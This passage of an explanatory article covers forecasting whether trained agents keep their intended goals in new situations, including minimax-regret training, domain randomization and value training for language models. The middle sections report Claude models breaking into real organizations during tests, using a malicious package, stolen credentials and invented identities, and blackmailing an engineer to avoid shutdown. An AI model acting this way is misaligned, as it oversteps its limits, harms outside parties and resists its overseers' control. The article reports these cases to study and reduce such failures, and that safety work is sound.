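The paper gives an exact condition for ruling out an act. In the simplest case, the system knows nothing else about the patient and the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure. Let q be the share of training patients who had the new blood pressure naturally, and let g be the advantage of the better treatment among them. For these patients the drug changes nothing, so the better treatment keeps its advantage of g. For everyone else the internal model might predict anything, including total failure of the better treatment and total success of the worse one. An observer can rule out the worse treatment only if

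q × g > 1 − q

An advantage of 12 percentage points is enough when q is 0.9, but it must be more than 66 points when q is 0.6. If q is a half or less, no advantage is enough. In the example, q is 0.4 and g is 0.5, so the condition fails by a wide margin. A situation that had no weight in training has a q of zero, so behaviour in training rules out nothing there.

Two further results limit what an observer can predict from behavioural data. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the data cannot rule out any act. If the agent's own utility could be unrelated to the one the observer measured, the data do not constrain its choices in a new environment, which is the difficulty in CoinRun. Watching an agent that has mastered several environments does narrow the range of choices it might make.

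These bounds allow for every internal model that fits the behaviour, however odd. Brown and Young did better than such bounds would suggest because they also used the training history and the behaviour of similar agents, and real networks probably learn a narrower range of models than is logically possible. A safety guarantee, though, has to cover the full range. Bellot and colleagues' results are a good reason to be suspicious of a confident forecast based only on a clean training record.

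### What a capable agent must have learned

A theorem about capable agents makes the picture somewhat less bleak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that accept goals as input, including goals with many steps in a fixed order. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to n steps with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability. Then its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities, the chances of each next state after each act. The error in a probability P is at most

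√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent reaches only half the best possible success rate on those goals, the error is at most 0.14.

The reconstruction offers the agent pairs of goals and records which one it pursues. To estimate how often a certain door opens, for instance, the two goals could be "open it at least k times in 50 tries" and "open it fewer than k times". A competent agent switches from the first goal to the second when k exceeds the number of openings it is likely to achieve. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the reconstruction was fairly accurate even for agents that failed completely at some goals. A counterpart to the theorem shows that the policies of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities.

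If an agent meets the theorem's condition and is given a new goal in a familiar environment, it has the information it needs to pursue that goal, even if training never included it, so inability is a poor reason to expect it to fail. The theorem doesn't cover agents that take no goal as input, like the one in CoinRun, and can't be used to predict which of two goals that coincided in training such an agent will pursue. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the environment. Finally, it proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

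Behaviour is harder to forecast when the environment changes. The two medical models make the same predictions about training patients, so reconstructing those predictions would not distinguish the models. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion by showing that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals, because transition probabilities don't show which of two simultaneous variables influences the other. An agent can therefore adapt well to new goals and still be unpredictable in a new environment.

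### Real targets in simulated exercises

The clearest recent cases of a mismatch between the described and the actual situation come from tests of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models broke into the systems of real organizations during testing before release. The incidents affected people outside the tests.

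Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the models were online because of a configuration error.

- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Its written reasoning repeatedly described all this as simulated.
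- Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but treated it as part of the exercise, since it shared a name with the fictional target.
- An internal research model decided that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped its attack when it realized that this was wrong.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a third party's machine. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, it had first tried eight times to leave an exercise that it had accidentally made impossible.

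In July, Anthropic had explained the first three incidents mainly as honest confusion about what was real. It withdrew that explanation in its September report, after reruns of the Mythos 5 case with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognize them as real. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuing the task.

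Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and did not find one. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common during training, which suggests that the training environments weren't directly rewarding it. Adding more environments designed for alignment training made the biased reasoning less common.

The rule reading suggests a hypothesis that goes beyond those findings. If every target in training was simulated, a policy that attacks whatever it can reach and a policy that spares real targets would have had the same J. Training would not have favoured the second, and general habits of finishing the task would have determined what the policy did. The hypothesis would explain the flat rate of biased reasoning, since a tie in J creates no pressure in either direction, but many other explanations would fit a flat rate too. Testing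 it would require checking the training record for real or ambiguous targets and how much weight they had.

A pure tie can't fully explain this behaviour. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was conclusive, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when testers added clues that it wasn't authorized. Both policies distinguished permitted from forbidden targets to some extent, but they needed far more evidence than their developer would have wanted.

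A separate incident makes mistaken belief look like an even weaker explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately turned on internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* describes how the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the institute's researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in versions where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

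Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, and three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. So the situation alone doesn't determine the behaviour, and a forecast for one model can't be assumed to hold for another. The comparison doesn't show why the models behaved differently, because their training scenarios, scores and starting weights may all differ.

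Forecasting from tests like these is difficult because they have to be simulated, since nobody can responsibly let a model attack real targets to see whether it will. In Anthropic's recreation of the PyPI incident and similar tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in one exercise about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30 per cent of the time. In the recreation, the newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. With a real target, they might behave better, or they might wrongly conclude that it was simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful acts in simulations as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. That seems the safer assumption, because Mythos 5 also described the real internet as simulated.

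## Choose training so that the rule holds in deployment

Someone who can still retrain a network can change which scenarios training includes, how it combines their scores, and what the network learns from the examples. Each change can make the rule hold up better in deployment, but each can fail in a different way.

### Widen or reweight the scenarios

In robotics the usual method is domain randomization. Engineers train a policy in a simulator and vary settings such as friction, mass and sensor delay between episodes, hoping that the real robot falls somewhere in the range. *Physical AI* (2026) writes the objective as an average over settings ξ, drawn from a distribution p that the engineers choose:

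max_θ E_{ξ∼p} [ J(π_θ; ξ) ]

The result is still the best rule for a training distribution, so training on cases that never occur in deployment can make the policy perform worse there. In the go/stop example, suppose the policy can't tell the cases apart and the engineers raise B's weight from 10 to 40 per cent as a precaution. The best rule is then to stop. If B never occurs in deployment, the policy earns 0 every time, while going would have earned 10. A policy that can tell the cases apart doesn't have this problem, and a robot with memory may be able to distinguish them by estimating the friction from its first few steps.

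Real robots show a similar trade-off. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges of randomization for a walking humanoid. The error in its forward speed was lowest with the middle range, at 0.201 metres per second, compared with 0.345 for the narrow range and 0.265 for the wide one.

Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, ran a broader comparison, with 18 simulated control tasks, three learning algorithms and five levels of randomization. The narrowest range varied body mass by 15 per cent either way, and the widest ran from half to 1.8 times the normal mass. The team then tested the policies in conditions that only the two widest ranges fully covered. Those two didn't consistently beat the narrower ones. On a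 task that involves spinning an object with a finger, the narrowest range did well although every test condition lay outside it. (The team tested only the best of its training runs, and only in simulation.)

Hamed and colleagues suggest that a wide range of training settings makes the task harder to learn and leaves less experience with each one. It also gives each setting less weight, so a policy with the same average regret can have more regret on the setting that matches the real robot.

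*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the real system first, then randomizing only the simulator settings that remain uncertain. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) studies fitting the distribution of those settings to recordings from the real environment. For robot arms, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background or lighting.

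The same approach works to some extent for language models that use software tools. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on requests with typos, duplicate tool names and misleading tool descriptions. They then tested it with a tool that returns an error on the first call, a problem they had left out of training. These errors lowered its accuracy by 23.1 percentage points, compared with 31.5 points for a model trained on clean data, which was more likely to give up after the error.

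In another test, accuracy on misleading descriptions rose more when training included them. Training on only the other faults raised it from 18.8 to 23.0 per cent, and a training set of the same size that included misleading descriptions raised it to 30.3 per cent.

### Replace the average with a worst case

Designers who don't know how often each scenario will occur can stop averaging altogether. Minimax expected regret, an idea that goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951, chooses the policy whose largest regret in any scenario is as small as possible:

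min_π max_s regret(π, s)

The policy that can't tell A from B and goes with probability g has regret 10(1 − g) in A and 20g in B. The larger regret is smallest when the two are equal, at g = 1/3. The table compares minimizing the worst regret with maximizing the average score and with maximin, which maximizes the worst score.

| Criterion | Chance of going | Average score with 10% B | Largest regret |
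|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 100% | 7 | 20 |
| Minimax regret | 33% | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Maximin score | 0% | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret gives up two thirds of the average score to protect against a mix of cases that may never arise.

If the policy can tell the cases apart, this conflict disappears, because going in A and stopping in B gives the best average and no regret in either case. The criteria still differ in which imperfect policies they rule out. If B has a weight of 0.001, always going falls only 0.02 short of the best average, so training on the average might easily stop there, even though the policy's largest regret is still 20. Maximin is worse in this respect, because no policy can earn more than 0 in B, so a policy that stops everywhere counts as optimal.

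### Near-optimal policies with the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) applies this difference to a setting with a true goal, which determines the score, and a proxy goal. In most training levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. The rest are "distinguishing" levels, where some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than C below the best possible on the true goal. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Scores run from 0 to 1, and training finds some policy within ε of the optimum for its objective.

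Their first theorem covers training on the average. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy that training could accept pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best score there. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

training shortfall ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α ≤ ε

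With α and ε both at 0.001, β at 1 and C at 0.9, a policy can be within 0.001 of the best average in training but more than 0.9 below the best average in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. Whether training finds it depends on the architecture and the training history, as in Brown and Young's mazes.

By the second theorem, any policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum is also within ε of the best score in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is at most ε under any mix. Conversely, a policy within ε of the best score under every possible mix is within ε of the minimax-regret optimum.

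The guarantee weakens when the policy can't observe everything that matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the permitted shortfall then grows by the gap between the smallest achievable worst-case regret and the smallest regret achievable in deployment. This gap can be large. For the go/stop policy with g = 1/3, always stopping would have no regret if deployment consisted only of B, but the minimax policy loses 6.7 on average in every case.

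Both theorems also assume that the trainers can produce distinguishing levels and score them correctly. A faulty score would be especially harmful under minimax-regret training. The tidying robot described earlier, which never tried pressing its own reward button, has its largest regret in rooms where it can reach the button, so the training would concentrate on those rooms and teach it to press the button.

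### The mouse and the cheese

To test the theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three kinds of maze. In the first, a mouse had to reach cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner, so the proxy was "go to the corner". In the second, the cheese was nearly always on a dish, so the proxy was "go to the dish". In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Collecting every key worked well in most training levels, which had 3 keys and 10 chests, but wasted time in distinguishing levels, which had 10 keys and 3 chests.

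The team varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in 10 and measured how well the trained agents did on those levels. Under ordinary training, which samples levels at their given frequencies, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10 per cent of training in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze.

The regret-based methods train on a store of 4,096 levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. PLR⊥ fills the store only by sampling from the usual level generator, while ACCEL also makes small random edits to stored levels. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods taught the agent the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels. When ACCEL used the exact regret, it performed well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested.

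Exact regret requires knowing the best possible score in each level. The team could calculate that score because the mazes were small, but this is impossible in most complex tasks. The practical substitute is the highest score the agent has achieved in that level. With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the key maze. The agent rarely got a high score by chance in levels with few chests, so those levels seemed to offer little room for improvement, and ACCEL rarely trained the agent on them.

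Longer ordinary training helped a little. In the dish maze, when one level in 1,000 was a distinguishing level, agents gradually learned the right goal as training continued past 200 million steps. When distinguishing levels were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The team also tried maximin training, which looks for levels with low scores instead of high regret. In the corner maze, the mouse could not reach the cheese in about 80 per cent of the stored levels. The agents learned so little that they failed in ordinary levels as well.

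Estimating regret remains the main obstacle. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) point out that one common estimate is high when the agent does better than expected, although it usually does worse than expected on hard levels. Their own estimate is better at identifying hard levels, but it can also be high for impossible ones, so they score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent, which may include the one with the highest regret.

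### Worst cases over a list of hypotheses

The infra-Bayesian agents of Aryal and colleagues, which one-box in Newcomb's problem, are another worst-case design. They use maximin only over uncertainty to which the designer assigns no probabilities, and ordinary probabilities for the rest. They calculate the best policy from an explicit list of hypotheses rather than relying on a trained network.

In one experiment, an agent chooses between two levers. The first gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities can change before every pull, perhaps to the agent's disadvantage. The agent always pulls the second lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4, and it keeps doing so even if the first has given more reward so far. A policy that minimized the worst-case regret would instead pull the first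 lever 37.5 per cent of the time.

A second experiment shows that caution can reduce reward. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in a risky world the first lever occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, whereas the ordinary Bayesian agents in the table do, and they choose the lever with the higher expected reward.

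| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

When most worlds are risky, the infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations, and far better than one with the wrong expectations. When most worlds are safe, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times that of the well-informed Bayesian. Each pull of the worse lever adds 0.4 to an agent's regret, so 39.6 is equivalent to 99 such pulls. Aryal and colleagues study two-lever problems with a handful of hypotheses and leave continuous states and neural networks to later work.

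### Change what training teaches

The methods described so far need a simulator or a list of hypotheses that includes the dangerous cases. Nobody can list every situation a chatbot might face, so developers of language models also try to teach the models something that will carry over to new situations.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to stop its Claude 4 models from misbehaving in fictional tests, where they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of conversations without tool use, but in the tests the model acted on its own with access to email. The team concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned from pretraining text, including stories about misbehaving AIs. Consistent with this,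 Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one of the tests when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team gave different kinds of extra training to Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
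| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI reasoning about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data is the least like the tests, because in it the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. This data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the tests, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour.

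What the answers in the advice data taught mattered more than which situations they covered. Claude drafted these answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, barely lower than with no extra training. They admit that they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

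Training models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well also cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools that the model didn't need also made safety training carry over better to the tests.

Such documents can determine which value a model extends to new cases when its fine-tuning data fits more than one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. The reason was affordability in one set and American origin in the other. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same data, which contained only the cheese preferences and fitted both values equally well. Afterwards the first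 copy preferred cheaper options in art, fashion and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

Li and colleagues used the same method against misbehaviour like that in Anthropic's tests. Training on documents explaining the intended behaviour, then fine-tuning on simple conversations, cut the rate of misbehaviour from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, left the rates at 48 and 14 per cent respectively. With enough data, however, fine-tuning alone did as well as the combination in the second model.

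Training on material that closely resembles a test can also make the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the tests and reached a blackmail rate near zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Good results on tests kept separate from training are better evidence, but still limited. Anthropic has applied its newer methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, which scored zero on these tests, yet Opus 4.7 was involved in one of the break-ins at real organizations described earlier.

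### Somebody has to state the set

Training for the worst case instead of an average means the designer no longer has to weight the scenarios, but someone must still choose which scenarios to include. In the mouse experiments, when every training level had the cheese in the corner, regret-based training could teach the right goal only if the edits could move the cheese. Whoever wrote the editing program therefore decided which worst case the agent would learn from. Likewise, if the true probability for Aryal and colleagues' second lever is 0.2, the agent's guarantee of 0.4 no longer holds.

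Minimax regret also depends on which policies are available. Suppose a policy can't tell A from B and must always take the same act. Going has a largest regret of 20 and stopping has one of 10, so it should stop. Now add a third act, sprinting, which pays 40 in A and −100 in B:

| Act | Regret in A | Regret in B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Stop | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Sprint | 0 | 100 | 100 |

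Adding sprinting makes going the minimax-regret choice, although sprinting is the worst of the three options and nothing about going or stopping has changed. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable alternative. Giving a network a new tool may therefore change its minimax-regret rule, even for tasks where the tool is useless. By contrast, *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes that adding an option never reverses maximin's ranking of the existing ones.

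Teaching reasons doesn't avoid the question either. Somebody writes the constitution and decides which held-out tests count as evidence that the lesson carried over.

### Checks before deployment

1. Write down the score, the scenarios and their weights for each training stage. If training used a worst case, write down the set it covered and the policies it compared.
2. List the facts that the policy can't observe and estimate how often each will be true in deployment.
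3. Measure the score separately for each type of scenario, including rare ones produced on purpose. For a randomized simulator, test both the normal settings and settings held out of training.
4. For each goal that coincided with the intended one in training, build a test in which the two lead to different acts.
5. Keep at least one set of tests that nobody has used as a model for training data.
6. Write down the forecast for each test before running it.
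7. Run the tests on the final weights, with the sampling method and tools that the deployed system will use, and repeat them after any further training.
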